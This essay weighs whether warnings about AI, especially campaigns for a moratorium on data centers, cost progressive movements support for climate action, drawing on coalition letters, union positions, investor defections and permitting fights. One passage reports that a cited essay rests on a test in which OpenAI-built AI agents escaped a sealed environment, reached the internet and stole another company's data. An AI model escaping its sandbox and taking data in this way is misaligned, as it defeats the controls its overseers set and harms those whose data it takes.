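# Does caution about AI cost progressive movements support for climate action?

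## What the question asks and how it arose

In December 2025 more than 230 American organizations, most of them environmental groups, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers, the large computing facilities that run artificial intelligence (AI). The moratorium would legally pause their approval and construction until the government had adequate rules in place. The environmental group Food & Water Watch convened the signers. It had made the same demand alone in October and, by its own account in *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), was probably the first national organization to do so. In the letter to Congress, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), the signers wrote mostly about energy and money. They warned that a tripling of data centers within five years would use as much electricity as about 30 million households. Fossil fuels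 supplied 56 percent of data centers' power, and the signers largely blamed the building boom for a 21.3 percent rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024. They also cited water use and lost jobs.

The signers included the Campaign for Renewable Energy, United For Clean Energy and the Long Beach Alliance for Clean Energy. As their names suggest, these groups want more clean energy, meaning electricity from low-carbon sources along with the storage and power lines it needs. So one movement was asking the country to build clean energy much faster and to stop building data centers. These requests are compatible, since a country can put up wind turbines and refuse data centers, and if gas and coal supply most of the electricity for data centers, refusing them avoids some emissions. The dispute is political, over whether a movement that warns loudly about AI loses people, money or goodwill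 that its climate program depends on.

The letter came at a low point for American climate politics. The Trump administration had spent 2025 attacking environmental rules and climate policies, and on December 31 the Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice organizations, shut down. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, describes how Saul Levin, the network's director of campaigns, immediately joined the fight against data centers. A group chat that Levin had started for local opponents had grown to about 350 members. With Washington hostile and voters worried about the cost of living, data centers were a nearby target that opponents could connect to electricity bills.

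The campaign then grew quickly. By June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a moratorium bill, and more than 520 organizations had signed a second letter, according to the convener's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In July, New York State adopted a one-year moratorium. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’: Industry quails at Hochul's data center pause*, found that AI's advocates feared Democrats elsewhere would follow.

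### Why climate policy means building

Most of the gases that warm the planet come from burning coal, oil and gas. Replacing these fuels requires other ways to heat homes, make steel and travel, and much of the equipment is already on sale. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, calculated in its *Net Zero Roadmap* (2023) that measures using available technology, such as renewables and electrification, could deliver more than 80 percent of the emissions cuts required by 2030. The Energy Transitions Commission, an international coalition of companies and experts, likewise says in its *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) that the shift is a matter of speed and delivery, not technology.

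Meeting climate goals requires a very large amount of construction, and present efforts fall well short. Governments agreed in 2023 to triple the world's renewable capacity by 2030. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *World Breaks Renewable Records but Must Move Faster to Hit 2030 Tripling Goal* (2025), the world added a record 582 gigawatts in 2024 and would have to add 1,122 gigawatts every year after that to reach the target. The IEA's *Modern, smart and expanded grids are essential for successful energy transitions* estimates that countries would also have to add or refurbish 80 million kilometers of power lines by 2040 to meet their national climate goals, as much as the whole existing grid. In the IEA's latest outlook, emissions may peak in 2025, but the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to Evans (2026) in *IEA*, a summary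 for the news site Carbon Brief.

Climate policy is therefore held back less by a lack of inventions than by a lack of permits, capital and neighbors who will accept a pylon. It needs all three for decades, under governments of different parties. A determined minority in the right place can often stop something, but building this much requires broad consent, so a loss of support should worry climate campaigners more than most.

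Some of the signers opposed particular technologies long before AI came up. They include the Coalition for a Nuclear Free Great Lakes, Nuclear Watch South and the Coalition to Stop CO2 Pipelines, while the IEA counts more nuclear power and carbon capture among the requirements for a net-zero world. It would therefore be a mistake to blame every lost project on warnings about AI.

### Who the progressive movements are

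"Progressive movements" is a loose term. Here it mainly means climate and environmental organizations, but it also includes labor unions, civil-rights, peace, consumer and faith groups, socialist organizations, and the left wing of the Democratic Party and its counterparts in Britain and the rest of Europe. The signers of the 2025 letter covered much of that range, including Physicians for Social Responsibility, Consumer Watchdog, a Unitarian Universalist network and two local branches of the Democratic Socialists of America.

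These groups do not all take the same position. Davidson (2025), in *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium*, observed that the signers came from the most progressive end of the environmental movement and included no center-left organizations. Some of the absent organizations have since moved closer to the signers' position. In October 2026 the Sierra Club and the League of Conservation Voters were preparing a $250,000 advertising campaign against data centers that run on fossil fuels, the energy news site Heatmap reported in *The Data Center Backlash Is Coming for Permitting Reform* (2026). Companies that build solar and wind farms are allies of climate policy but not progressives, so a movement can lose their support without losing any members.

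### Caution and dismissal

Caution about AI means publicly warning about its dangers or asking governments to slow, limit or regulate it. People use "caution" for messages that have little in common.

A catastrophic-risk warning is a message that advanced AI could kill very many people or escape human control. A clear example is a 2026 essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Its author, who has spent a lifetime in movements against war and racism, now considers the race to build more powerful AI the most urgent threat humanity faces. The essay's main evidence is a test in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a sealed environment, reached the open internet and stole data from another company. The author wants governments to license the training of large new systems and to pause development where nobody can show that it is safe. The author also accepts that AI has benefits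 in medicine and science, and rejects a general halt to data centers because hospitals and universities depend on them.

Present-harm warnings concern things people feel now, such as lost jobs, higher bills, pollution or damage to children. In October 2025 the Center for Biological Diversity and hundreds of other environmental groups spoke up for Americans who want to protect "their kids, their neighborhoods, and their wallets" from massive data centers. Their modest demand was that the administration and Congress leave federal and state authorities the power to regulate the AI industry.

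Opposition to data centers is a form of caution that focuses on the buildings. In *Tell Congress* (2026), the climate group 350.org gave its supporters a model message to send to their senators about household bills and new fossil fuel plants. The message did not address what AI systems do once they are running, so a person could send it and still use a chatbot every day. Groups also differ in what they demand. The Wilderness Society, a land conservation group, backs a moratorium on public lands. In *How We Rallied a Big Coalition to Stop a Shady Data Center Bill*, the lawyers of Earthjustice say they want data centers to disclose and reduce their impacts, pay for their own electricity and run on clean energy, which would let many of them go ahead.

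Campaigners often mix these messages. The 2025 letter combined opposition to data centers with a warning about jobs, and the Common Dreams author values local fights over water and power partly because the largest AI models cannot be built or run without land, permits and electricity. The distinctions still matter when weighing evidence, since a voter who agrees with a complaint about bills may be unmoved by warnings of extinction, or the reverse. A finding about one kind of message is therefore weak evidence about the others until they are tested too.

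Dismissal is the view that AI is overhyped and does not do what its makers say. It is easy to confuse with caution because both annoy the AI industry. A mild example is the phrase "so-called 'artificial intelligence'" in the Food & Water Watch press release of December 2025. Yet the letter released with it cited an AI executive's forecast that the technology could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A product that does not work is unlikely to cause mass unemployment, though employers can fire people in favor of a poor substitute. Dismissal fits well with opposition to data centers, since it implies that the gas burned to power them is wasted. It is hard to reconcile with warnings of catastrophic risk, which assume that AI works and will get better. Evidence that dismissal puts people off would therefore not show that caution does.

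### What counts as a political cost

A political cost is a loss of votes, allies, money, active supporters or approved clean energy projects that a movement suffers because it took a position. It is hard to show that the position caused the loss, since movements lose all of these for many other reasons.

Votes are the most familiar form of support, and people often confuse them with survey answers. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which about 70 percent of Americans oppose the construction of AI data centers in their area. That figure does not measure how many of them would change their vote over the issue.

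A movement can lose allies and money less visibly, as when a donor stops returning calls or a company spends its lobbying budget elsewhere. Disagreement is also easily mistaken for a loss of support. Senator Maria Cantwell, who wants more renewables, shrugged off the moratorium in the week of the letter, but a senator can reject one demand and still vote for the rest. Active supporters, the people who give evenings and weekends, are far fewer than voters, and their support may shift in the opposite direction, since a fight that bores or irritates the general public can still draw many people to meetings.

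Of these measures, approved projects are the closest to the goal of climate policy, because a wind farm with a permit will cut emissions once built, regardless of local opinion about AI. This measure is also the slowest to change and the hardest to trace to anything a campaigner said.

A position can gain on one of these counts and lose on another. One example is the argument in Washington over permitting reform, which would change federal law to shorten the reviews that power lines, pipelines and solar farms must pass. By the fall of 2026, when senators produced a compromise permitting bill, environmental groups had gained new recruits and a national coalition by fighting data centers. Heatmap pointed out that any progress on such a bill would also help data centers and some of the fossil fuel plants that supply them. Within days, 185 groups had opposed the bill, as Trotter (2026) announced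 in *185 Groups Slam Permitting Reform’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers*.

The clean power industry had taken the opposite position. The American Clean Power Association had joined other energy trade groups in urging Congress to pass an earlier permitting bill, the SPEED Act. The Solar Energy Industries Association says permitting delays put more than $121 billion of investment at risk, a figure from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that helps the association's case. So the stance that won the groups active supporters also put them at odds with natural allies over a law that might get more clean projects approved.

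The size of that loss depends on disputed facts. If the bill would mainly speed up gas plants for data centers, stopping it would not harm the climate. The opponents also do not see themselves as blocking renewables. In a letter published by Friends of the Earth, 120 organizations rejected fast-tracking for data centers, in permitting reform or any other bill, and accused the administration of abusing emergency powers to derail renewable projects. AI was not the only source of resistance, since campaigners on public lands and pipelines were already mobilized when the bill appeared.

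### True warnings and costly ones

Whether a warning is true is a separate question from whether giving it loses political support, and people on every side of this argument confuse the two. If AI systems can escape human control, they are just as dangerous when saying so loses elections. The signers of the 2025 letter could be wrong about why electricity rates rose and still persuade a voter with a high bill.

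Knowing how much support for climate action a movement would lose by urging caution about AI does not settle what it should do. Someone convinced that AI could kill millions has reason to say so even if doing so causes serious harm to climate policy, just as climate campaigners kept talking about warming through years when few voters wanted to hear it. But they would still find an honest estimate of the lost support useful, because there may be a way to give the same warning and lose less.

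Strategists and campaigners have given roughly four answers to the question of cost.

- Warnings about AI drive away politicians, investors and technology companies that climate policy needs, so progressives should tone them down.
- People back a green future only when they can believe in it, which takes confidence in technology generally, and a movement that keeps warning about AI wears that confidence away.
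- Caution about AI is popular, and progressives who voice it gain votes and recruits they would not otherwise have.
- A movement can be strict about AI and in a hurry about clean energy at the same time, and what it pays for this depends on which dangers it warns about and what it asks for.

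## The argument that warnings about AI drive away climate allies

People who want progressives to tone down their warnings about AI seldom set out their whole case. In April 2026 Third Way, a centrist advocacy group, told Democrats to embrace data center growth and called a moratorium "understandable" though "misguided", as Acharya and Portuondo (2026) report in *Centrist group*. A writer on the left, in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), called it a "massive strategic blunder for the Left", chiefly because it would concentrate wealth further. The version that matters for climate policy runs as follows:

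1. Climate policy needs voters, companies, unions and donors who are enthusiastic about technology.
2. These people hear warnings about AI as hostility to technology.
3. Some of them then stop helping.
4. Climate policy loses more when they go than it gains from the people the warnings attract.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. There is good evidence that climate policy depends on technology companies and construction unions, but much weaker evidence that warnings about AI have driven them away. Nobody has measured whether the warnings lose more support for climate action than they gain.

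### The companies and unions that build clean energy

Solar farm developers usually have to show a bank that somebody will buy their electricity. Technology companies are increasingly those buyers, signing contracts for a project's output years ahead. Corporations announced deals for 55.9 gigawatts of clean power in 2025, and Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 49 percent of the total, according to BloombergNEF's *Corporate Clean Energy Buying Fell in 2025 After Nearly a Decade* (2026). Smaller buyers were dropping out as costs and policy uncertainty rose, and the number of companies signing deals in the United States fell by half in a year, to 33. With so few buyers, the market would be badly hurt if the largest ones lost interest.

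It is less clear that a warning from a climate group could make these companies lose interest. They need huge amounts of electricity and a secure supply, which S&P Global gives as the reason for their purchases. By February 2026 the four had about 135 gigawatts of clean capacity under contract. They also use gas. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *One Affordability Battle After Another* cites data showing that the number of American gas plants in development to meet data center demand tripled in two years. Solar power that Amazon buys for a new data center meets new demand, so it does not close a coal plant.

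An essay in the Sanford Journal of Public Policy concedes that technology companies could finance a substantial part of a cleaner power system, but calls it naive to expect them to do so out of goodwill. On that view, the companies help climate policy partly because people put pressure on them, and a movement that went quiet to keep them friendly might get less clean power from them.

The climate movement needs construction unions because their members do the building. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports that Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), attributes the unions' recent growth to data centers and power plants, but also to Biden-era laws that subsidized battery factories, energy efficiency and better power lines. For many members, data centers are now the bigger source of work. They account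 for at least 40 percent of work hours for the building trades around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half for an electricians' local in the Washington area.

These unions were always conditional allies. The plumbers' and laborers' unions supported the Keystone XL oil pipeline against environmentalists, as the UnHerd columnist Michael Lind (2026) points out. If they oppose environmental groups again over data centers, AI will be one more reason for a disagreement that already existed.

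### What sounds like hostility to technology

Lind, for example, hears hostility, and thinks many progressives who oppose data centers really object to "industrial development as such". Lind notes that the same groups fought nuclear power and offshore drilling with similar lists of reasons. Alex Pfeiffer, a former aide to President Trump, compares opponents of data centers to the anti-nuclear movement in the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026). American utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974, but after 1978 they ordered none for three decades. By the time the country tried again, its suppliers and skilled workers had dispersed. Pfeiffer blames the protesters and gives little weight to other causes, such as rising construction costs and slower growth in demand for electricity.

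Climate groups are unlikely to lose the support of either writer, because neither supported them in the first place. Jason Parker, who heads the Virginia State Building and Construction Trades Council, is closer to the sort of person the argument is about. If lawmakers give in to the public on data centers, he asked, "what can we build? What industry are we allowed to have?" (Plautz, 2026, *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*).

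But Parker was talking about lost work, and the unions' record suggests that they object far more to proposed bans than to warnings. In January 2026 NABTU (2026) endorsed a Senate bill, the Power for the People Act, that would encourage data centers to supply their own electricity, cover the extra costs they cause and meet labor standards. In Maine, unions supported a bill to study possible restrictions on data centers, but stopped supporting it when lawmakers added a temporary ban. The governor vetoed the bill.

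Conditions on data centers can also alienate allies if they seem likely to stop construction. A Colorado bill would have imposed clean energy requirements on data centers, and its sponsor, State Senator Cathy Kipp, added tax incentives to win over labor. Unions still opposed it. A warning about catastrophic risk doesn't threaten anyone's contract unless it comes with a demand to stop building.

Even Lind considers worries about water and electricity prices legitimate, and thinks people who oppose all regulation of AI are as misguided as the "technophobes". In a Gallup survey that Lind cites, half of local opponents gave effects on resources as a reason for their opposition, and only 4 percent mentioned fear or distrust of AI itself.

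### Who has actually withdrawn

The December 2025 letter calling for a national moratorium drew little enthusiasm in Congress, even from Democrats with strong climate records. Senator Maria Cantwell told Davidson that the signers should instead call for an energy plan that lets renewables meet the new demand. Senator Ed Markey praised the signers' advocacy and promised to keep working with environmental groups, but did not endorse a moratorium. Senator Ron Wyden would not endorse one yet either.

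The disagreement did not carry over to one later vote. In November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up the compromise permitting bill, which most environmental groups opposed. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) lists Cantwell and Markey among the 25. They may have had their own reasons, but they had not broken with the groups.

Meanwhile, the demand for a data center moratorium became more respectable. In June 2026 Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, endorsed a national moratorium. Party leader Hakeem Jeffries kept his distance from it, as Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*. By November Republican senator Josh Hawley was also calling for a moratorium, and Democrat Raphael Warnock had backed one for Georgia, according to Newsweek's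 *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Most members of Congress still do not support a national pause, but supporting one no longer places a politician on the fringe of one party.

Environmental groups and the clean power industry were still split over the permitting bill when Congress gave it final approval on December 1, 2026. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026) reports that renewable energy companies, the fossil fuel industry and labor unions supported the bill, while most environmental groups opposed it. The clean power industry wanted the law because wind and solar farms need long transmission lines that are hard to get permits for.

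Caution about AI was only part of this dispute. Abigail Dillen, president of Earthjustice Action, attacked the bill for speeding up "dirty data centers", weakening environmental protections, affronting tribal sovereignty and giving Trump more power. The industry that broke with the environmental groups still supported clean energy, and its campaign for permits continued without them and succeeded.

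Colorado is a better example of a loss to climate policy. Climate Jobs Colorado, a labor coalition that supports environmental policy, was among the opponents of Kipp's bill. It argued that the bill could push construction to states such as Wyoming, where data centers might burn fossil fuels. Kipp withdrew the bill in May 2026. A demand for limits on data centers had put climate-minded unions and legislators on opposite sides of a clean energy rule. If the coalition was right about Wyoming, though, the rule would have done less for the climate than Kipp hoped.

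Nationally, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union (UA) complained in *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026) that Pallone had "blindsided allies and opponents alike". The electrical workers' union urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby against a moratorium. But Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that National Nurses United endorsed the moratorium bill and that the flight attendants' president wants a slowdown. The main union federation, the AFL-CIO, settled on asking for union labor in data center construction and for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs. Caution about AI therefore wins support from some unions while straining relations with others. The strained relations matter more for climate policy, because the unions opposed to a moratorium include the workers who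 build power lines.

### The investors who turned to Trump in 2024

The best-known departures are those of a few rich technology investors. In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in a 90-minute podcast, citing AI policy among their reasons. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, quotes Andreessen warning that President Biden's executive order on AI would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of large companies protected from startups. Andreessen also said that White House officials had threatened to classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government once did with nuclear physics. Horowitz worried most about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful, and blamed it for ending nearly all innovation in Europe. These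 endorsements fit the argument, because both investors saw caution about AI as an attack on technology and gave it as a reason for changing sides.

But they had other grievances, and at least one was stronger. The Biden administration had proposed that people with more than $100 million pay a 25 percent tax on unrealized capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets they have not sold. Andreessen called this the "final straw" and "the thing that tipped me hard". Both men were also angry about the administration's treatment of cryptocurrency, in which their firm had invested heavily. Dave Karpf, in *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, dismisses their whole program as "just a VC wish list".

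Andreessen also grew disaffected with Democrats long before there was an AI policy to object to. In a Hoover Institution interview after the election, Andreessen dated the break to 2013, when young employees at social media companies became politically active and the companies began arguing over rules on hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen still supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, but had serious doubts by 2018 or 2019.

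David Sacks, another investor, is an even weaker example. He gave money to Mitt Romney in 2012 and to Clinton in 2016, sat out 2020, and backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Ron DeSantis before settling on Trump, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *David Sacks Tried the 2024 Alternatives. Now He's All In on Trump* (2024). In his endorsement, quoted by the website MEAWW, Sacks gave economic, foreign and border policy and legal fairness as his reasons. AI came up the next day on Fox News, where he complained that Biden was hostile to both crypto and AI, as Lopez (2024) reported in *Top Silicon Valley investor predicts 'cascade' of Trump support*.

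Not all the departures were complete. Fortune (2024) reported that by October 2024 Horowitz had decided to give money to Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president and the new Democratic nominee, but that the firm kept its position because Harris's technology policies were still unknown.

AI regulation probably helped to push away a handful of investors who had several other reasons to leave. They were reacting to a president's order, and there is no sign in their explanations that warnings from climate groups mattered. Their departure may still have hurt climate policy, since the candidate they helped attacked it as president. But even if progressives had kept quiet about AI, the investors would still have had the tax proposal and the crypto cases as reasons to leave.

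### Why resisting AI might not work for Britain

British progressives face a different version of the problem, because most of the leading AI companies are American. *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast*, an essay on LabourList, a news site for Labour Party supporters, argues that treating AI as a harm to be resisted "just doesn't work for a country like the UK", which sells services to the world and relies heavily on American technology investment. According to the essay, if Britain limited AI development or shut out the big companies, it would miss the economic gains and lose what influence it has in Washington and San Francisco. The essay proposes that Labour instead spread the gains from AI, protect workers and press companies to reduce their climate footprint.

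The essay calls for taking AI's extreme risks seriously and criticizes people on the left who treat the technology as fancy autocomplete. It never claims that warnings about AI would drive away climate allies. Any cost to climate policy would come through the economy, since a poorer Britain would have less to spend on wind farms and heat pumps. This is a reason to avoid policies that deter investment, but politicians could still warn about AI as loudly as before.

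Other contributors to the same site see restraint as an asset. LabourList's *AI regulation is key to Labour's climate credibility* (2026) cites a finding by the energy regulator, Ofgem, that proposed data centers could need more electricity than the country now uses at peak demand. Developers will not build all of these, but a government that promised clean power would have trouble explaining why even a fraction of that electricity came from gas. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), the Labour MP Alex Sobel reports that more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. The statement they signed also includes a promise to secure AI's benefits, which may have made it easier for technology enthusiasts to join.

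### Counting who leaves and who joins

The final premise is about quantities. The example below uses made-up numbers, not survey data, to show what would make it true.

Suppose a warning about AI reaches 1,000,000 people. Of these, 200,000 are technology-minded supporters of climate action, and 5 percent of them leave because of the warning. Another 400,000 are worried about AI but take no part in climate politics, and 2 percent of them join. The rest do not react.

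| Group | People reached | Share that moves | Change in supporters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technology-minded supporters | 200,000 | 5% leave | −10,000 |
| Worried about AI, not engaged | 400,000 | 2% join | +8,000 |
| Net result | | | −2,000 |

The movement breaks even when the number joining equals the number leaving. That takes 10,000 recruits out of 400,000 people, or 2.5 percent. More generally, the break-even joining rate is the share of supporters who leave, multiplied by the size of their group and divided by the size of the worried group:

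5% × 200,000 ÷ 400,000 = 2.5%

Because the worried group is twice as large in this example, a warning gains the movement more people than it loses if the worried join at more than half the rate at which supporters leave. If 3 percent join, the movement gains 2,000 people. It gains the same number if 2 percent join but only 3 percent of supporters leave. Small changes in either guess reverse the result, and such changes are hard to detect. An experiment would need roughly 14,000 people reading each message to reliably distinguish one that recruits 2 percent of its readers from one that recruits 2.5 percent.

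The pool of possible recruits seems large. In University of Pennsylvania surveys, the share of Americans who oppose local data centers rose from 49 percent in March 2026 to 61 percent in July, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) reported that the advocacy group Climate Power saw this backlash as an opening for Democrats. But opposing a nearby data center does not make someone part of a climate movement, and the same person may also object to a nearby solar farm.

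Counting heads also assumes that everyone is equally useful. If the average person who leaves gave twice as much money or time as the average recruit, the break-even rate in the example would double to 5 percent. The gap is far wider with large donors. A dinner for Trump that Sacks co-hosted in 2024 raised more than $12 million, according to Jacobin's *Tech Turncoats* (2024). Matching that would take 480,000 people giving $25 each, more than the entire worried group in the example.

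There are even fewer legislators, and their votes count directly. The House passed the permitting bill by 249 to 176 with the support of 46 Democrats. Had all 46 voted no, it would have failed by 203 to 222. For environmental groups trying to stop the bill, those 46 Democrats mattered more than many thousands of new members, unless the new members lived in the right districts and called their representatives. A single legislator can also strengthen a campaign by joining it. When Pallone endorsed a moratorium, the campaign gained the support of the senior Democrat on the committee that writes energy law.

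## The argument that a believable green future needs confidence in technology

The unions and investors who object to limits on AI are mostly reacting to particular demands. Some strategists worry about slower damage, which could happen even if warnings about AI drove no one away. They think people support climate policy only when they want the future it promises and believe somebody can build it.

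The strongest version of the argument starts with the fact that climate policy requires people to accept pylons, new heating systems and public spending now, for benefits that mostly arrive decades later. Few of them can judge for themselves whether a grid battery will work, so they rely on a general impression of whether new technology makes life better. If the movement that wants the batteries spends years warning that AI, the most prominent new technology, is dangerous and its makers dishonest, some listeners may come to doubt the batteries too. They would then lose their technological optimism, meaning here the belief that technology will largely solve climate change.

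Most of this argument is reasonable, but it relies on the doubtful assumption that people have one general confidence in technology, so that those who lose confidence in AI also lose it in solar power. The best-known writers in this tradition argue that hope and building things are important, but few of them mention AI.

### Dreams and nightmares

In 2004 Michael Shellenberger, a political strategist, and Ted Nordhaus, a pollster, argued in *The Death of Environmentalism* that the American environmental movement could no longer deal with global warming. Both had worked for large environmental organizations. They released the essay at a meeting of the foundations that paid for the campaigns it criticized (Salon, 2005). They had interviewed more than 25 of the movement's leaders, thinkers and funders, and concluded that 15 years and hundreds of millions of dollars had produced "strikingly little".

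They complained mainly that no environmental leader was offering a vision of the future to match the size of the crisis. They thought apocalyptic scenarios tended to leave potential supporters feeling helpless and isolated, and pointed out that Martin Luther King did not give an "I have a nightmare" speech. They also worried that public support was broad but shallow, and cited a survey in which the share of Americans who considered most environmental activists extremists rose from 32 percent in 1996 to 41 percent in 2000.

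As an alternative, they promoted the New Apollo Project, a ten-year investment program to free the United States from oil and create millions of jobs. Their polling found that more than 80 percent of "Reagan Democrats", blue-collar voters who had grown suspicious of government and environmentalism, supported it. But that figure came from the plan's own promoters, and people readily tell pollsters that they support new jobs.

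The essay is a case for hope, and only loosely for technology. Shellenberger and Nordhaus mocked the idea that fluorescent light bulbs and hybrid cars would win over Washington, and they valued Apollo more for its vision than for its technical details. Peter Teague, the foundation director who wrote the foreword, complained that environmentalists were too afraid of frightening people. No prominent leader would publicly connect a recent series of violent hurricanes in Florida to warming. Teague's advice is compatible with the rest of the essay if a frightening message comes with a plan big enough to meet the threat. On that reading, progressives could warn about AI too, as long as they had something to offer.

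The hopeful message then disappointed its own advocates. In a 2011 speech, summarized in *The Long Death of Environmentalism*, Shellenberger and Nordhaus said that "fantasies about green jobs" had cut short the rethinking they had called for. Campaigners had promised jobs that cap and trade, a system of tradable pollution permits, could not deliver. The two men also said that *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about global warming, had backfired, because more Americans thought the news exaggerated the problem after the film came out. The timing alone does not show that the film was responsible. But if their account is right, a frightening message and a hopeful one both failed within a few years, and the hopeful one failed because people could not build what it promised.

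### What the optimists want to build

Technology became central in the Breakthrough Institute's *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), which Shellenberger, Nordhaus and Teague wrote with 15 others. Ecomodernists want to protect nature by using technology to reduce how much people need from nature. The manifesto calls meaningful climate action "fundamentally a technological challenge", arguing that even dramatic limits on consumption per person would not cut emissions enough.

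The argument's key concept is decoupling, the separation of human well-being from environmental damage. In relative decoupling, damage grows more slowly than the economy, as when output rises by 3 percent and emissions rise by 1 percent. In absolute decoupling, which climate policy ultimately needs, emissions fall while the economy grows. The political claim is that poor countries will always put development ahead of cutting emissions when the two conflict, so clean energy has to become cheap and plentiful enough to remove the conflict.

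An Ecomodernist Manifesto expresses confidence in some technologies but not others. It expresses doubt that most forms of renewable energy could supply a growing world economy, because of the land they require, and presents better solar cells, advanced nuclear reactors and fusion as more promising long-term options. It also says that technological progress is not inevitable and that governments should regulate its hazards. Ecomodernists can reject most biofuels and still be optimistic about technology, so someone who rejects data centers is not necessarily hostile to technology either.

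The most influential recent version of this argument is *Abundance*, by the journalists Klein and Thompson (2025). They argue that America has too little housing, clean energy and infrastructure because it has chosen not to build more. They blame both parties but focus on the left, especially on well-meant environmental laws that now obstruct clean energy. They say the world still has a chance of avoiding catastrophic warming because, over ten years, the cost of solar power fell by 89 percent and that of onshore wind by almost 70 percent. In Britain, the Guardian's *Reform's tales of wasteland Britain won't work* (2025) reported that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was taking the book to the beach, and recommended its optimism about energy and housing to the left.

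Klein and Thompson claim that failing to build loses votes. They note that the 2024 swing toward Trump was largest in Democratic states and cities, reaching 21 points in Queens and 22 in the Bronx. They think voters there were reacting to how liberals had governed. That may be part of the explanation, but the swing could also reflect anger about inflation or immigration, and the figures don't measure attitudes to technology.

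The book's remedy is to deliver homes and power plants so that people can see government working, because more cheerful talk about technology would not be enough. Klein and Thompson also observe that renewable energy is often easier to build in Republican states than in Democratic ones, despite Republican opposition to climate policy. This counts against the view that clean energy depends on faith in a green future. Developers seem to build wind and solar farms where the rules and the land suit them, whether or not the neighbors share that faith.

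### Where AI comes in

Neither *The Death of Environmentalism* nor the manifesto uses AI to make its case. In *Abundance*, AI appears mainly in the opening scene, set in 2050, where it has raised productivity so much that most people can finish a week's work in a few days without losing pay. The shorter week also depends on labor rights and economic reforms, and the public shares in AI's profits because the technology is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity". A progressive who wants to tax and regulate AI companies could endorse this.

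Klein and Thompson's argument about homes and power lines would hardly change if their book left out AI. Peter Leyden, who writes about the future of technology, criticizes this in *The Missing Tech Case for How We Create an Era of Abundance* (2025). He thinks political reform will not be enough and that AI could soon make scarce things cheap. Klein and Thompson are more guarded. They praise the British writer Aaron Bastani, whose *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* puts AI, renewable energy and gene editing at the center of a world without scarcity or compulsory work. But they add that the same technologies could speed up inequality and despair if governments handle them badly.

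*The left needs its own version of techno-optimism* (Fontanella-Khan, 2025), the essay that launched the Guardian series Breakthrough, applies the argument more directly to AI. Fontanella-Khan describes today's left as "either fearful, agnostic or hostile towards technology", and argues that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are good at confronting technology monopolies but lack a bold idea of what science could do for everyone else. The essay cites AI's part in two Nobel prizes in 2024 and its use in designing proteins for medicine as reasons for hope.

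Even so, Fontanella-Khan does not ask the left to stop warning about technology. The essay rejects the optimism of Silicon Valley billionaires as incompatible with left-wing values, and takes seriously the concern that projects to enhance human beings could revive eugenics. It concludes that technology can do good or harm and that the left should fight to direct it. It advises adding a hopeful program to the criticism, but does not estimate how much support, if any, the criticism loses.

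Ruy Teixeira, a political analyst who often criticizes Democrats from the center, argues that the left should have embraced techno-optimism because rapid technological advance is key to rising living standards. He makes this argument, drawing on the socialist writer Leigh Phillips, in a passage reprinted in Cold War Daily's *Why does the left cede technological progress to the libertarians?* (2025). Cold War Daily agrees but traces the left's alienation from technology to about 1973, when an oil crisis and stagnation followed the failure of advanced weapons to win the Vietnam War. If that is right, the left lost confidence in technology decades before the current warnings about AI, and dropping those warnings would not restore it.

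The Guardian's *Black Mirror's pessimism porn won't lead us to a better future* (2025) is the clearest attack on catastrophic warnings. In it, Louis Anslow criticizes a television series about technology going wrong and describes a "Frankenstein fallacy" in which people run from the speculative risks of new technology toward the proven dangers of the old. Anslow objects that people call AI a threat to humanity's existence while it speeds up cancer treatment and helps to find antibiotics. But both can be true, because a technology that cures diseases could still escape human control.

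Some technological optimists, such as James Hughes, see no need to choose between warning about AI and offering a hopeful political vision. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, Hughes (2026) told a London conference that the left "desperately needs a bold, forward-looking political vision", and he listed existential risks from AI among the dangers of the age, alongside the climate crisis and the far right. Survey research would be needed to show whether ordinary listeners can accept both the warning and the vision.

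### The nuclear precedent

Anslow's main historical example is nuclear power. Anslow argues that fear of it pushed the United States and Germany toward coal and oil, while France overcame the same fear and now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. Nuclear power is the best available example of environmentalists opposing a technology that would have helped the climate.

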